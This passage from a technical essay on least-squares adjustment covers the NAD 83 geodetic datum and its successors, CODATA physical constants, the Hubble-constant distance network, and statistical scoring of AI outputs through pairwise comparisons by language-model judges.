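The adjustment had 1,785,772 observations of 266,436 stations, and 928,735 unknowns. About 533,000 of the unknowns were latitudes and longitudes. Most of the others must have been the bearings of the instruments' zero marks, which Clarke also had to count in Britain. The redundancy was about 857,000, or 0.48 per observation, close to the average that Kavouras reports for geodetic networks.

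The *n*³ ÷ 6 rule gives about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ multiplications for a direct solution, which would take a computer doing ten million a second more than 400 years. But nearly all the coefficients were zero, because most measurements link only stations within sight of each other, and NGS used this to divide up the work. Its method is named after the German geodesist Friedrich Robert Helmert, who described it in 1880.

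In the earlier example with four heights, the first block contains the lines A–B, B–C and A–C, and the second contains C–D and D–A. Station A is fixed at 0 m, so C is the only unknown height that belongs to both blocks. C is therefore a junction point, while B and D are interior points.

The normal equations of the first block are

2B − C = 5.00

−B + 2C = 20.02

Eliminating B leaves 1.5C = 22.52. The second block gives

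2D − C = 9.04

C − D = 3.00

and eliminating D leaves 0.5C = 7.52. Adding the two remaining equations gives 2C = 30.04, so C is 15.02 m. Substituting this back into each block gives 10.01 m for B and 12.03 m for D. These are exactly the heights that the single adjustment gave.

If the surveyor had solved the first block alone for C, he would have got 15.013 m. Clarke worked this way, block by block, and his result depended on the order of the blocks. In Helmert's method the surveyor instead carries forward the equation 1.5C = 22.52, where 1.5 is the weight of the first block's evidence about C. He solves for C only after adding the evidence from the second block.

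NGS divided the mainland United States into 161 blocks and combined them two at a time, which created another 160 blocks, for a total of 321. The Geodetic Survey of Canada reduced its own network in the same way until only 953 unknowns remained, all on the border. The two agencies then combined their equations, and each solved the combined equations separately as a check on the other. They repeated the whole solution from the improved positions. The three cycles of US computations took more than 940 hours on a large IBM computer.

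The new datum also removed two causes of distortion that better arithmetic would not have fixed. The agency computed how far sea level lies above or below the ellipsoid at 193,241 stations, to reduce distances to the right surface. In California, Nevada, Alaska and Hawaii, it used a model of ground movement to convert old measurements to the values surveyors would have observed on 31 December 1983. Without the model, ground movement from an earthquake between two surveys would have looked like an error in one of them.

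### Three rounds of checking

Before any of this, the agency had to type in about 2.5 million observations and find the mistakes in them. It checked them in three rounds, each covering a larger area.

In the first round it adjusted each survey project, averaging about 70 stations, separately and with minimal constraints, so a large residual pointed to a typing error or a survey blunder rather than a distorted NAD 27 position. The adjustment also showed whether enough measurements connected the stations. Staff corrected the data and reran the program, up to four times for one project, and then discarded the coordinates. They dropped several hundred projects and added several hundred others, which left 4,997.

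A project whose distances were all too long by the same proportion would still pass a check of its internal consistency. So in the second round NGS regrouped the data by location, regardless of project, into 843 blocks of 300 to 500 stations. This meant adjusting surveys by different people in different decades together, so an error that was consistent within one project could conflict with neighbouring surveys.

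The third round was the continental adjustment. Most of the problems found in this round involved observations that crossed block boundaries, which no earlier round had fully tested. NGS made small corrections after the first and second solutions. The adjustment used about 1.7 million of the observations. Many of the rest were sightings of nearby reference marks that did not become part of the main network.

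The project cost NGS about $37 million. In 1973 the federal task force had estimated $10.8 million, which left out the cost of computerizing the old records. Inflation explains some of the difference. The largest expense was building the data base, which included typing in and checking the archive. New surveys took less than a quarter of the money, and the block adjustment took less than a tenth.

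### Positions from satellites

NGS had also meant to strengthen the network on the ground, but it completed only about half of a planned 6,000 km of new surveys. It had proposed 600 new bases and 600 new azimuths but observed only about 60 of each. Satellite data made up for much of the shortfall.

From 1973 to 1978, NGS and other federal agencies set up Doppler receivers at about 600 stations. Operators recorded at least 40 satellite passes at each station, which took 5 to 12 days. A worldwide network of 20 tracking stations supplied the satellites' orbits. Satellites orbit the Earth's centre of mass, so each receiver's position is relative to that centre and does not depend on the surrounding triangulation.

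The 1927 datum had a single fixed station, Meades Ranch, and triangulation errors accumulated outward from it. NAD 83 had hundreds of anchors spread over the continent. NGS also weighted these anchors instead of holding them fixed, so it could test each one.

Comparisons with other satellite and radio methods showed that the relative positions of Doppler stations were accurate to 30–60 cm, regardless of the distance between them. Good ground surveying, accurate to one part in 100,000, has an error of 10 cm over 10 km and 10 m over 1,000 km. The two methods are equally accurate at about 50 km, so triangulation fixed the local detail and satellite measurements controlled the shape of the continent.

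The Doppler positions also had errors in common, which agreement among hundreds of stations could not reveal. NGS found them by comparison with laser measurements to satellites and with very long baseline interferometry, in which widely separated radio telescopes receive the same signal from a distant object in space. Before using the Doppler coordinates to define the datum, NGS moved their origin by 4.5 m along the Earth's axis, reduced their scale by 0.6 parts in a million and rotated them by 0.814 arcseconds. At 40° north, that rotation moves every point by about 19 m east or west. Part of the rotation only reflected a different convention for where longitude starts, but the shift of origin and the change of scale corrected real errors.

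Even after the corrections, the centre of NAD 83 is about 2.24 m from the Earth's centre of mass, according to the Wisconsin State Cartographer's Office's *NSRS2022* (2026). The 1.7 million ground observations could not have revealed this shift because all the stations share it.

### The smooth shift and the irregular one

The change from NAD 27 to NAD 83 moved published coordinates by up to 100 m, or about 4 mm on a 1:24,000 map. Most of the shift came from the change of reference surface. NAD 27 used an ellipsoid placed to suit North America, while NAD 83 uses one meant to be centred on the Earth. This part of the shift varies smoothly from place to place, and a formula with a few constants can describe it.

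The remainder came from removing the old distortions, and it exceeds 15 m in places. It depends on which surveyors fitted which arc between which stations, and in what order, so no formula can predict it. Anyone converting an old map has to interpolate from the changes at nearby stations. *NADCON 5.0* (Smith and Bilich, 2017) documents the current NGS program for doing this, which uses grids of local shifts. The program covers 44 conversions in nine regions, many of them between successive versions of NAD 83.

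### GPS and the return of the layers

NAD 83 has so many versions because it was soon out of date. Global Positioning System (GPS) receivers could measure the vector between two stations (its length and direction in three dimensions) to within a few centimetres, while the Doppler positions that controlled the 1983 network over long distances were good only to decimetres. Maralyn Vorhauer, who directed the 2007 readjustment, writes in The American Surveyor article *National Readjustment of 2007* that almost as soon as the agency had finished NAD 83, it became clear that the new coordinates could not serve as control for GPS surveys.

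NGS then spent 20 years collecting GPS measurements, mostly state by state, and went back to working in layers. It adjusted the most accurate surveys in a state first, held the results fixed, fitted the next most accurate surveys to them, and so on. Within a state this usually worked well, probably because each layer was much more accurate than the next. But neighbouring states were adjusted separately, so positions did not match at the border when a project crossed it. Most states needed two readjustments. Each new set of coordinates had its own date, and surveyors could not easily tell whether stations with different dates were consistent.

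| Version of NAD 83 | Date | Main new data | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 1986 | angles, distances, Doppler | whole continent at once |
| First GPS versions | 1986–1996 | GPS | state by state, in layers |
| Second GPS versions | 1997–2006 | GPS | state by state, in layers |
| NSRS2007 | 2007 | GPS | whole country at once |
| 2011 | 2011 | GPS | whole country at once |

In 2003 the agency planned a national readjustment and at first intended to use layers again. Tests showed that the layered method did not produce valid estimates of accuracy, so it returned to Helmert blocking, with one block for each state. It ran a separate free adjustment of each of nearly 5,000 GPS projects to find blunders and rescale the stated uncertainties, then combined the projects. The final adjustment, finished on 8 February 2007, had 67,708 stations and 302,171 vectors. Each vector has three components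 and each station three coordinates, so the redundancy was about 0.78 per measured component, compared with 0.48 in 1986.

This adjustment did hold the continuously operating reference stations fixed. These are permanent GPS receivers whose positions NGS knew far better than those of ordinary survey marks. By the 1 ÷ (1 + *k*²) rule, holding them fixed should have done little harm unless one of their published positions was wrong.

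Another nationwide adjustment followed in 2011. Smith and Bilich's map of the changes between 2007 and 2011 has a pattern they call "residual plate rotation". North America moves as a nearly rigid plate, and some of that movement had remained in the coordinates.

### The planned replacement

NGS now plans to replace NAD 83 instead of readjusting it. The new system has four reference frames, one each for the North American, Pacific, Caribbean and Mariana plates, and a new datum for heights. It relies mainly on satellites and permanent receivers. A surveyor can measure a position directly from these anchors instead of through a chain of older surveys, but any error in the orbits or receiver coordinates will affect all users. Marks in the ground remain useful if surveyors remeasure them, but they no longer provide the primary control.

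Every coordinate in the new system also has a date. GPS World's *Plate tectonics and NGS's new NSRS terrestrial reference frames* (2026) gives the example of a permanent station at Columbia, South Carolina, which moves about 14 mm a year in a global frame, or about 10 cm between 2020 and 2027. In the new North American frame, which rotates with the plate, the station's coordinates change by 12 mm over the same period. The changes are larger near the Pacific coast, where plates meet, and NGS has a second model for movement within a plate.

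The replacement is years late. According to a history on the National Geodetic Survey (NGS) website, the original target was 2018. In 2013 the agency moved it to 2022, and the new frames still have that year in their names. NGS released the first preliminary products for testing on 17 June 2025. In May 2026 its *Public testing period ends on specific NSRS Modernization products* (2026) declared the frames, the height datum and the map projections stable enough for other organisations to plan around. *Modernizing the National Spatial Reference System*, a page by NGS's parent body, NOAA, reports that on 15 September 2026 NGS released test versions of the tools for finding, converting and computing coordinates. The page warns against using them for official work.

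The National Geodetic Survey (NGS) will stop accepting new survey data under the current system on 13 January 2027, and GPS World expects official adoption in the first quarter of that year. This schedule looks tight because NGS has promised at least six months of testing after it releases the last component. If the September tools were the last, testing will run until at least the middle of March. GovCIO Media & Research's *NOAA Nears Rollout of Its Modernized National Spatial Reference System* (2026) gives the target for full federal adoption only as 2027. NAD 83 remains official until the new system is adopted. NGS says federal civilian agencies will then have five years to change over.

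## Disagreeing data in the CODATA constants, 1998 to 2026

Cohen and Taylor made several of their 1973 constants less accurate by discarding two measurements that seemed to conflict with the rest. Their successors on the CODATA task group now keep most conflicting measurements and multiply the stated uncertainties until the disagreement is consistent with random scatter. The group has repeated its adjustment every four years since 1998. The latest, for 2022, was published in April 2025, and on that schedule the next should include results up to the end of 2026.

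### Input data and adjusted constants

Mohr, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *CODATA recommended values of the fundamental physical constants*, report that the 2022 adjustment had 133 measurements and theoretical estimates, which they call input data, and 79 unknowns, which they call adjusted constants. The redundancy is therefore 54. An observational equation links each input datum to the adjusted constants, as a row of the design matrix links a height difference to two heights. For example, physicists can measure *h*/*m* for an atom of mass *m* by hitting it with light and seeing how fast it recoils. The equation is

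*h* ÷ *m* = (*A*ₑ ÷ *A*) × (*cα*² ÷ 2*R*)

where *A* and *A*ₑ are the masses of the atom and the electron on a scale that gives a carbon-12 atom a mass of 12, *c* is the speed of light, *α* is the fine-structure constant and *R* is the Rydberg constant. Physicists know everything on the right except *α* very accurately, so the recoil in effect measures *α*.

The group now allows for error in theoretical formulas, which Cohen and DuMond treated as exact in 1955, when a wrong coefficient spoiled their result. It adds an unknown correction to the formula and an input datum that estimates this correction as zero, with an uncertainty equal to the likely size of the omitted terms. Each correction adds one unknown and one datum, so the redundancy does not change. Hydrogen and deuterium alone account for 25 of these data. Theory can still be wrong by more than its stated uncertainty. CODATA's *Report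 for the 26th meeting of the Consultative Committee for Units (CCU)* describes two independent calculations of a later coefficient in the same series as the wrong one from 1955. The calculations disagreed enough for the group to multiply the uncertainty by 2.1.

The calculation also includes the correlations between data that share a source of error.

Some of the data, on the spacing of atoms in silicon crystals, form a small levelling network. Laboratories can measure a spacing directly by combining X-ray and optical interferometers, or compare two crystals by X-ray diffraction, which gives only the fractional difference between their spacings. The 2022 data include 13 such comparisons, linking eight crystals and an ideal one. If every spacing were 1% larger, all 13 would stay the same, so the comparisons alone have a datum defect of one. Four direct measurements, on three of the crystals,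 remove it.

The direct measurements for two crystals, MO* and WASO 04, differ by 101 parts in a billion. X-ray comparison of the crystals gave 103 ± 28, so the two methods agree well. But three of the four direct measurements came from one Italian institute, INRIM, and this check would not detect a scale error common to all three. The fourth, which a German laboratory made in 1981, agrees with INRIM's value for the same crystal to 32 parts in a billion. Its uncertainty is 62, about four times INRIM's, so it would reveal only a large shared error.

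### The rule about small weights

The group also calculates a self-sensitivity coefficient for each input datum, the share that the datum contributes to its own adjusted value. When errors are independent, this is 1 minus the redundancy number that geodesists use. A datum with a coefficient of 0.01 then has a redundancy number of 0.99, so the other data check it almost completely and it has almost no influence on the result.

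In some past adjustments the group dropped data with coefficients below 0.01. This simplifies the calculation and hardly changes the constants, but it can remove evidence of a conflict. In 2022 the group kept such data because some of the inputs disagreed badly and it wanted the recommended values to reflect everything relevant.

### Expansion factors

The first solution of the 2022 adjustment had a chi-squared of 109.6 and a Birge ratio of 1.42. (CODATA's report to the units committee, written before publication, gives 106.1 and 1.40.) Sound data with correct uncertainties would produce a chi-squared that large about once in 100,000 adjustments. Eight data with residuals more than twice their uncertainties contributed about 70% of the total. Six were energy differences in hydrogen and deuterium, with residuals of 2.5 to 3.4 times their uncertainties. The other two were atom-recoil measurements,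 with residuals of 2.3 times the uncertainty for rubidium and 4.7 times for caesium.

The group requires every residual to be 2 uncertainties or less. To meet this limit, it multiplies the uncertainties of a whole class of data by an expansion factor. The largest hydrogen residual was 3.4, so the factor for that class is 1.7, which reduces the residual to 2.

| Class of data | Number of input data | Expansion factor |
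|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen and deuterium energies, with their theoretical corrections | 54 | 1.7 |
| Atoms in which a muon replaces the electron | 6 | 1.7 |
| Data that determine the fine-structure constant | 6 | 2.5 |
| Gravitational constant (separate calculation) | 16 | 3.9 |

These factors reduced chi-squared to 44.2 and the Birge ratio to 0.90. The group had enlarged the uncertainties of 66 of the 133 data to accommodate eight of them.

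Expanding the uncertainties of a whole class means that nobody has to decide which experimenters made a mistake. But the relative weights within the class stay the same, so a bad measurement shifts the result as much as before. For Millikan's and Bearden's values of the electron's charge, the rule gives a factor of about 2.3. This raises the uncertainty of their average, 1.6003 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, from 0.0009 to 0.0020, so the modern value, 1.6022, lies just inside the range. Millikan's error still shifts the average, though, and a physicist who saw only the average and its uncertainty would not have known that the two experiments disagreed.

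The rule also misses errors in measurements that the other data barely constrain. The group divides each residual by the measurement's uncertainty, without Baarda's extra factor for how well the network checks the measurement, so a measurement with a redundancy number near zero always passes. For example, the 2022 value for the mass of the helium-4 nucleus depended on one University of Washington experiment, reported in 2006. The group had multiplied that experiment's uncertainty by 2.5 before the adjustment, because related Washington results conflicted with others from Heidelberg and Florida. No other data in the adjustment constrained the mass, so the residual was almost zero. In 2023, after the closing date, another group published a new measurement that differs from the recommended value by three standard errors.

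### Three values of the fine-structure constant

The largest conflict in the main adjustment is among three determinations of the fine-structure constant. In 2018 a Berkeley group measured the recoil of caesium atoms and obtained 137.035999046 ± 0.000000027 for the constant's inverse. In 2020 a Paris group measured the recoil of rubidium atoms and obtained 137.035999206 ± 0.000000011, which differs from the caesium value by 5.5 times their combined uncertainty. In 2023 a Northwestern University group measured the electron's magnetic moment and used quantum electrodynamics to obtain 137.035999166 ± 0.000000015, which is between the other two values but closer to the rubidium one.

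The weighted average depends somewhat on which of the three values is wrong. The table gives the average of the other two when one is left out, with no expansion factor.

| Experiment left out | Average | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| none | 137.035999178 | 0.000000008 |
| caesium recoil | 137.035999192 | 0.000000009 |
| rubidium recoil | 137.035999138 | 0.000000013 |
| electron magnetism | 137.035999183 | 0.000000010 |

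The recommended value is 137.035999177 ± 0.000000021. It is off by less than one uncertainty if the caesium experiment is wrong and the others are right, and by nearly two if the rubidium experiment is wrong. The expanded uncertainty therefore covers both cases, but the second less well.

The rubidium value is the most precise of the three, but that is not a strong reason to trust it. In the newer experiment, the Paris group found systematic effects that it had not recognised when it published its 2011 value. Correcting for them moved the result by 2.4 of the old standard errors. The Paris group could not correct the 2011 value, so the CODATA task group replaced it.

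Between 2018 and 2022 the recommended fine-structure constant changed by 4.5 times its 2018 uncertainty. Its new uncertainty is slightly larger than the old one, although the rubidium measurement had become eight times as precise and the magnetic one more than twice as precise. The change also affected 15 of the other 43 constants that Mohr and colleagues compare. For example, the electron's mass varies as 1/*α*², and the Thomson cross section, which describes how strongly an electron scatters light, varies as *α*⁶. Nearly all 15 changed by about 4.5 times their own uncertainties. These linked changes are best counted as one surprise, like the four that followed the 1973 error in the volt.

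### Constants fixed by definition

On 20 May 2019 a revision of the International System of Units gave exact values, by definition, to the charge of the electron, Planck's constant, the Boltzmann constant (which relates temperature to energy) and Avogadro's number. The speed of light had been exact since 1983. The task group chose the four new values in a special adjustment in 2017 so that the units would stay almost the same size.

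The change resembles a surveyor's choice of a different fixed station. Under the old definitions the magnetic constant *μ*₀, which sets the strength of the magnetic force between currents, was exact, and physicists measured *h* and *e*. These quantities satisfy

*μ*₀ = 2*hα* ÷ (*e*²*c*)

Now that *h*, *e* and *c* are exact, *μ*₀ has the same relative uncertainty as *α*, 1.6 parts in ten billion. The mass of a mole of carbon-12, once exactly 12 grams, is now also measured. Pure numbers such as *α* and the proton-to-electron mass ratio did not change, because they do not depend on the choice of units, just as a triangle's angles do not depend on its position or scale.

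The table gives the difference between each measured value and its old exact value, in parts per 100 billion.

| Adjustment | Magnetic constant | Molar mass of carbon-12 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | +20 ± 23 | +37 ± 45 |
| 2018 | +55 ± 15 | −35 ± 30 |
| 2022 | −13 ± 16 | +105 ± 31 |

From 2018 to 2022 the magnetic constant fell by 68 parts in 10¹¹ and the molar mass constant rose by 140 parts in 10¹¹, because the first varies as *α* and the second as 1/*α*². The disagreement between the caesium and rubidium experiments therefore affects a constant used in chemistry, although hardly any chemist would notice a change this small.

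A constant fixed by definition has no residual, so no experiment can show that it is wrong. This would be a danger in most networks, as the fixed stations of the 1927 American datum were, but it is harmless in the SI because the seven constants that define its seven base units are not tied together by any physical law. They form a minimal set of anchors and cannot distort the measurements. A slightly different value for Planck's constant would have made the kilogram a slightly different mass.

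The new definitions also removed a source of shared error. The Josephson effect gives a voltage from a frequency and the ratio 2*e*/*h*, which is now exact. National laboratories can therefore no longer agree on a volt several parts in a million too small, as they did in the 1970s.

### The size of the proton

The proton's radius affects the energy levels of hydrogen, because the electron spends a small part of its time inside the proton, where the electric attraction is weaker. For the states in which this matters most, the energy of level *n* is approximately

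−*hcR* ÷ *n*² + *Br*² ÷ *n*³

where *r* is the radius of the proton and *B* is a factor known from theory. The other corrections are also known from theory. Measured differences between levels thus give two unknowns, the Rydberg constant *R* and the radius *r*, and physicists need at least two different transitions to separate them.

A muon is a particle like the electron but about 207 times as heavy. When a muon replaces the electron in a hydrogen atom, it orbits about 200 times closer to the proton, so the proton's size affects the atom's energy levels much more. A 2013 measurement of such atoms therefore gives *r* almost by itself.

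The muonic data give a proton radius of 0.84060 ± 0.00066 femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ m), while ordinary hydrogen and deuterium give 0.8529. Mohr and colleagues put the difference at 2.8 times the combined uncertainty. They print the uncertainty of the second value as 0.0013, but this must be a mistake for 0.0043, because only 0.0043 fits both the factor of 2.8 and the relative uncertainty printed beside it. They conclude that the "proton radius 'puzzle' is not yet solved".

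The conflict is more serious than it appears in the final adjustment, because both uncertainties already include the factor of 1.7. Without that factor, the gap is about 4.8 times the combined uncertainty.

The deuteron, the nucleus of heavy hydrogen, shows the same gap of 2.8. This adds little evidence, because both values from ordinary atoms depend on the same Rydberg constant and on many of the same measurements. The six hydrogen and deuterium data with the worst residuals all deviate in the same direction. Independent random errors would all fall on the same side only about one time in 32, so a shared cause is plausible. However, the data are not fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that figure would imply.

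The recommended proton radius is 0.84075 ± 0.00064 femtometres, almost exactly the muonic value. The adjustment expanded the uncertainties of both sets of data by the same factor, which kept their relative weights. Because the muonic data are over six times as precise, they largely determine the result. If the muonic value is wrong, the recommended radius is also wrong, by about 19 times its stated uncertainty.

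The Rydberg constant would be wrong too. In ordinary hydrogen, the proton's size raises the lowest energy level by about 1.1 megahertz, in frequency units, and a radius of 0.8529 femtometres would add 33 kilohertz to that. Physicists know the frequency of the transition between the first two levels extremely well. To keep that frequency unchanged, *cR*, the Rydberg constant times the speed of light, would have to rise by 33 × (7/8) ÷ (3/4), or 38 kilohertz, which is more than ten times its stated uncertainty of 3.6 kilohertz.

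A third way to find the radius, scattering electrons off protons, might show which of the two is wrong, as the French triangles did for Roy's rejected base at Dunkirk. The 2018 adjustment included scattering results, but the group left them out in 2022 because experts disagree about how to analyse the data. Two recent data sets can agree or conflict, depending on how one treats the older of them. Their uncertainties are also more than ten times those of the muonic values, too large to settle the question.

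For the muon's own magnetism, the group instead left the theory out and based its recommended value on experiment alone. It did so because in 2022 the measured value differed from the theoretical one by 4.2 times the combined uncertainty, and the cause might have been physics that the theory lacks. The two experiments, at Brookhaven in 2006 and Fermilab in 2021, agree well, but they used the same storage-ring magnet, which was moved from one laboratory to the other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be with two magnets.

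### The gravitational constant

Newton's gravitational constant *G* sets the strength of the attraction between masses. No observational equation links it to another adjusted constant, so the group calculates it separately, as the weighted average of 16 measurements. This is like levelling a single line 16 times. The repetitions give a redundancy of 15, but no other route through the network leads to the same quantity.

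Twelve of the 16 experiments used a torsion balance, in which nearby masses twist an object hanging from a thin fibre or strip. The results scatter far more than expected from their uncertainties. The table gives some of the more precise ones, in units of 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

| Experiment | Method | *G* |
|---|---|---|
| Zurich, 2006 | change in a body's weight | 6.67425 ± 0.00012 |
| BIPM, near Paris, 2014 | torsion balance | 6.67554 ± 0.00016 |
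| Wuhan, 2018 | torsion balance, timing the swings | 6.674184 ± 0.000078 |
| Wuhan, 2018 | torsion balance, compensating the twist | 6.674484 ± 0.000077 |
| JILA, Colorado, 2018 | displacement of suspended bodies | 6.67260 ± 0.00025 |

The BIPM and JILA values differ by 440 parts in a million, nearly ten times their combined uncertainty. BIPM obtained 6.67559 in 2001 and almost the same value in 2014, using the same type of balance. Either *G* is near 6.6755, or something common to both BIPM experiments raised their results by the same amount, and their agreement fits either explanation. The two Wuhan values, which one group measured with two methods, differ by 2.7 times their combined uncertainty.

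With the stated uncertainties, chi-squared is nearly 200 for a redundancy of 15. The 2014 BIPM result has the largest residual, 7.75 times its uncertainty, and dividing 7.75 by 2 gives the expansion factor of 3.9. This one experiment therefore determines how much the group enlarges all 16 uncertainties. The factor does not change the average, 6.67430, but it raises the average's uncertainty from 0.00004 to 0.00015, or 22 parts in a million.

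The average is fairly stable. Leaving out the BIPM result of 2014 lowers it by half its uncertainty, to about 6.67422. Minimising the sum of the absolute residuals, each divided by its uncertainty, gives 6.67425. Six of the 16 measurements have self-sensitivity coefficients below 0.01, so the group would have dropped them under the older rule. All six are lower than the average. Dropping them would have raised it by only about 0.00003, but would also have hidden this pattern, which may deserve an explanation.

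None of these calculations tests for an error common to most of the experiments. A physicist who doubted Millikan's value for the electron's charge could calculate it from X-ray measurements of crystals, but nobody can calculate *G* from other constants. Satellite orbits give only the product of *G* and the Earth's mass, so they cannot reveal an error in *G*, which would be offset by an equal and opposite relative error in the mass.

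A different kind of experiment would be the best check. In 2022 researchers reported a new method that measures the gravitational coupling between vibrating beams, but its uncertainty of 1.7% is nearly 800 times that of the recommended value of *G*. No competitive new measurement was available for the 2022 adjustment, so it kept the 2018 value.

### The distances of galaxies

Astronomers have a better-connected network for the Hubble constant, the rate at which the Universe expands. They find it by dividing the speeds at which galaxies recede by their distances, which are harder to measure. One method uses Cepheids, stars that brighten and dim with a period that depends on their true brightness. Comparing Cepheids with the same period in two galaxies gives the ratio of the galaxies' distances. Exploding stars called type Ia supernovae extend such comparisons much further. If every distance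 doubled, these ratios would stay the same but the Hubble constant would halve, so the network has a datum defect of one.

*The Local Distance Network* (Casertano, Anand and colleagues, 2025) combined the main distance methods in one least-squares solution, accounting for the correlations between them. Its main anchors are three distances measured by geometry. The first comes from the parallaxes of Cepheids in our own galaxy, which are small yearly shifts in the stars' apparent positions. The second is the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy, which astronomers measure using pairs of stars that eclipse each other. Its stated uncertainty is about 1.1%. The third is the distance to the galaxy NGC 4258, which astronomers measure by tracking clouds of water vapour orbiting a black hole. Its stated uncertainty is about 1.5%.

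About 40 specialists, including rival groups, met in Bern in March 2025 and voted on which data to use before anyone calculated a result. This guards against the intellectual phase locking that Cohen and DuMond described. The solution gave a Hubble constant of 73.50 ± 0.81 kilometres per second per megaparsec (about 3.3 million light years). Its chi-squared was 117.6 for a redundancy of 119, so the data needed no expansion factors.

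The team then left out each anchor in turn.

| Anchor left out | Hubble constant |
|---|---|
| none | 73.50 ± 0.81 |
| Parallaxes in our galaxy | 73.61 ± 0.93 |
| Large Magellanic Cloud | 73.34 ± 0.85 |
| NGC 4258 | 73.08 ± 0.92 |

Leaving out NGC 4258 also removes every measurement that depends on it alone, and with them 13 of the 55 calibration supernovae. For a fair comparison, the team solved the network with NGC 4258 but without those supernovae and got 73.63 ± 0.86. The anchor and the measurements tied to it therefore account for a fall of 0.55, which is larger than the difference in the table but still smaller than the uncertainty.

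These shifts matter because cosmologists get a much lower figure, 67.24 ± 0.35, using the standard model of cosmology and radiation left over from the early Universe. The gap is 7.1 times the combined uncertainty, and still 5.9 times without NGC 4258. It would close only if all the distances were about 9% too short. An error of that size in one anchor would have made it disagree sharply with the other two.

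The solutions that each leave out one item share most of their data, so they would agree fairly well even if a shared part were wrong. The team also built two routes that share no anchors or calibrating steps. One uses Cepheids and supernovae, with anchors in our galaxy and the Magellanic Clouds, and gives 73.11 ± 0.92. The other starts from NGC 4258, uses other types of star and no supernovae, and gives 73.45 ± 1.78. Both routes still assume that nearby and distant objects of the same kind are alike.

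The redundancy helped the team find out why one method did not fit. Adding distances from the rotation speeds of spiral galaxies raised chi-squared to 285 for a redundancy of 194. The residuals showed that the galaxies used to calibrate that method scattered more than its uncertainties allowed, so Casertano and colleagues recommend leaving it out until somebody reassesses them.

They do not average their result with the figure from the early Universe. Under CODATA's rule, both uncertainties would be multiplied by an expansion factor of about 3.3, and the two values would combine to 68.2 ± 1.1. Neither residual would then exceed 2, but the average would be lower than the distance network's value by more than six times that value's original uncertainty. Averaging would also hide a disagreement that may point to a fault in the standard model of cosmology.

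## Scoring AI outputs by comparing them with each other, 2023 to 2026

Like astronomers with their ratios of distances, people who evaluate AI systems mostly have relative measurements. Few readers can score a chatbot's advice out of 100, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Human readers are slow and expensive, so evaluators now often use a language-model judge, which reads a question and two answers and picks the better one. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) traces the practice to two 2023 projects, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and calls it the dominant way of evaluating language models.

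Scoring AI outputs by comparing them with each other is the use of AI that most resembles a survey network. The methods come from the statistics of paired comparisons, but the equations are nearly the same as those for levelling.

### Scores that behave like heights

Evaluators usually turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a score *s* and assumes that

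log-odds that output *i* beats output *j* = *s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If one output wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the odds are 3 to 1, and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so its score is 1.10 higher than the other's.

As with levelled heights, adding the same constant to every score leaves the differences between them unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer scores 1.10 higher than another but not whether either is good, so one of ten answers to a question gets the top score even if all ten are wrong.

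A single comparison gives only a win or a loss, so evaluators need many comparisons. They usually score whole systems, and each question supplies one comparison between two systems' answers. If one system wins a share *p* of *n* comparisons, the standard error of its log-odds of winning is about 1 ÷ √(*np*(1 − *p*)).

| Win rate | Difference in score | Comparisons needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
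|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 400 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 417 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 533 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1,111 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2,105 |

Lopsided comparisons therefore measure differences inefficiently. If one system wins every time, the estimated log-odds are infinite, and the evaluator learns only that the gap is large.

Reference answers that experts have marked can serve as anchors. One anchor fixes the overall shift in the scores. A second is usually necessary because judges differ in how decisive they are, and a more decisive judge stretches every difference, like a levelling staff with the wrong graduations. Suppose experts gave two reference answers 40 and 70 marks, and the judge's comparisons put the second 1.5 above the first and a new answer 0.9 above the first. The new answer then gets 40 + 30 × 0.9 ÷ 1.5, or 58 marks. A third reference answer would provide a check on this conversion.

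### Gradient, curl and harmonic parts

Suppose a judge compares three systems, with 1,000 questions for each pair. A beats B 60% of the time, and B beats C 60% of the time. Each result has log-odds of 0.405, so A should beat C with log-odds of 0.81, or 69% of the time. If A beats C only 60% of the time, the triangle has a misclosure of 0.405. Its standard error is 0.11, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions for each pair, the standard error would be 0.35, and chance could easily explain the misclosure.

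An equal-weight adjustment spreads the misclosure over the three lines, which puts A above B and B above C by 0.27 each, and A above C by 0.54. The corresponding win rates are 57%, 57% and 63%.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues gave a general account of such misclosures in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008). They split any set of comparison data into three parts whose weighted sums of squares add up to that of the data.

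| Part | What it contains | Equivalent in levelling |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differences between one set of scores | adjusted height differences |
| Curl | inconsistency around triangles | misclosures of triangles |
| Harmonic | inconsistency around longer loops only | misclosures of loops that no triangles fill |

The gradient part is a least-squares adjustment. Yao (2011), in *HodgeRank on Random Graphs*, gives log-odds as one possible form of the data. If *Y* is the observed log-odds for a pair and *w* its weight, the evaluator chooses the scores that minimise

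the sum over all compared pairs of *w* × (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ − *Y*)²

This is the same calculation as for levelled heights, with log-odds in place of height differences. The usual Bradley–Terry fit maximises a likelihood instead, but with many comparisons it gives almost the same scores as least squares with weights of *np*(1 − *p*).

The residuals left after the adjustment are the sum of a curl part and a harmonic part. In the earlier example with four heights, the residuals were 1 cm on each of the four sides, all in the same direction around the ring, and zero on the diagonal from A to C. The diagonal divides the ring into two triangles, so these residuals are pure curl. If the surveyor had not measured the diagonal, the heights and the residuals on the sides would have been the same, but the residuals would have been harmonic because there would be no triangles.

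The distinction thus depends partly on which pairs were compared. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) notes that a model covering every pair has no harmonic part. In that case, according to *GL-LowPopArt* (2025), there is a set of scores that fits exactly if and only if every triangle closes.

In levelling, a misclosure always means that somebody made an error, because each hilltop has a height. Comparisons of AI outputs can fail to close without any error, because a judge may really prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity, and C to A for its brevity. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, and more comparisons would only measure the cycle more precisely.

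### Counting circular triads

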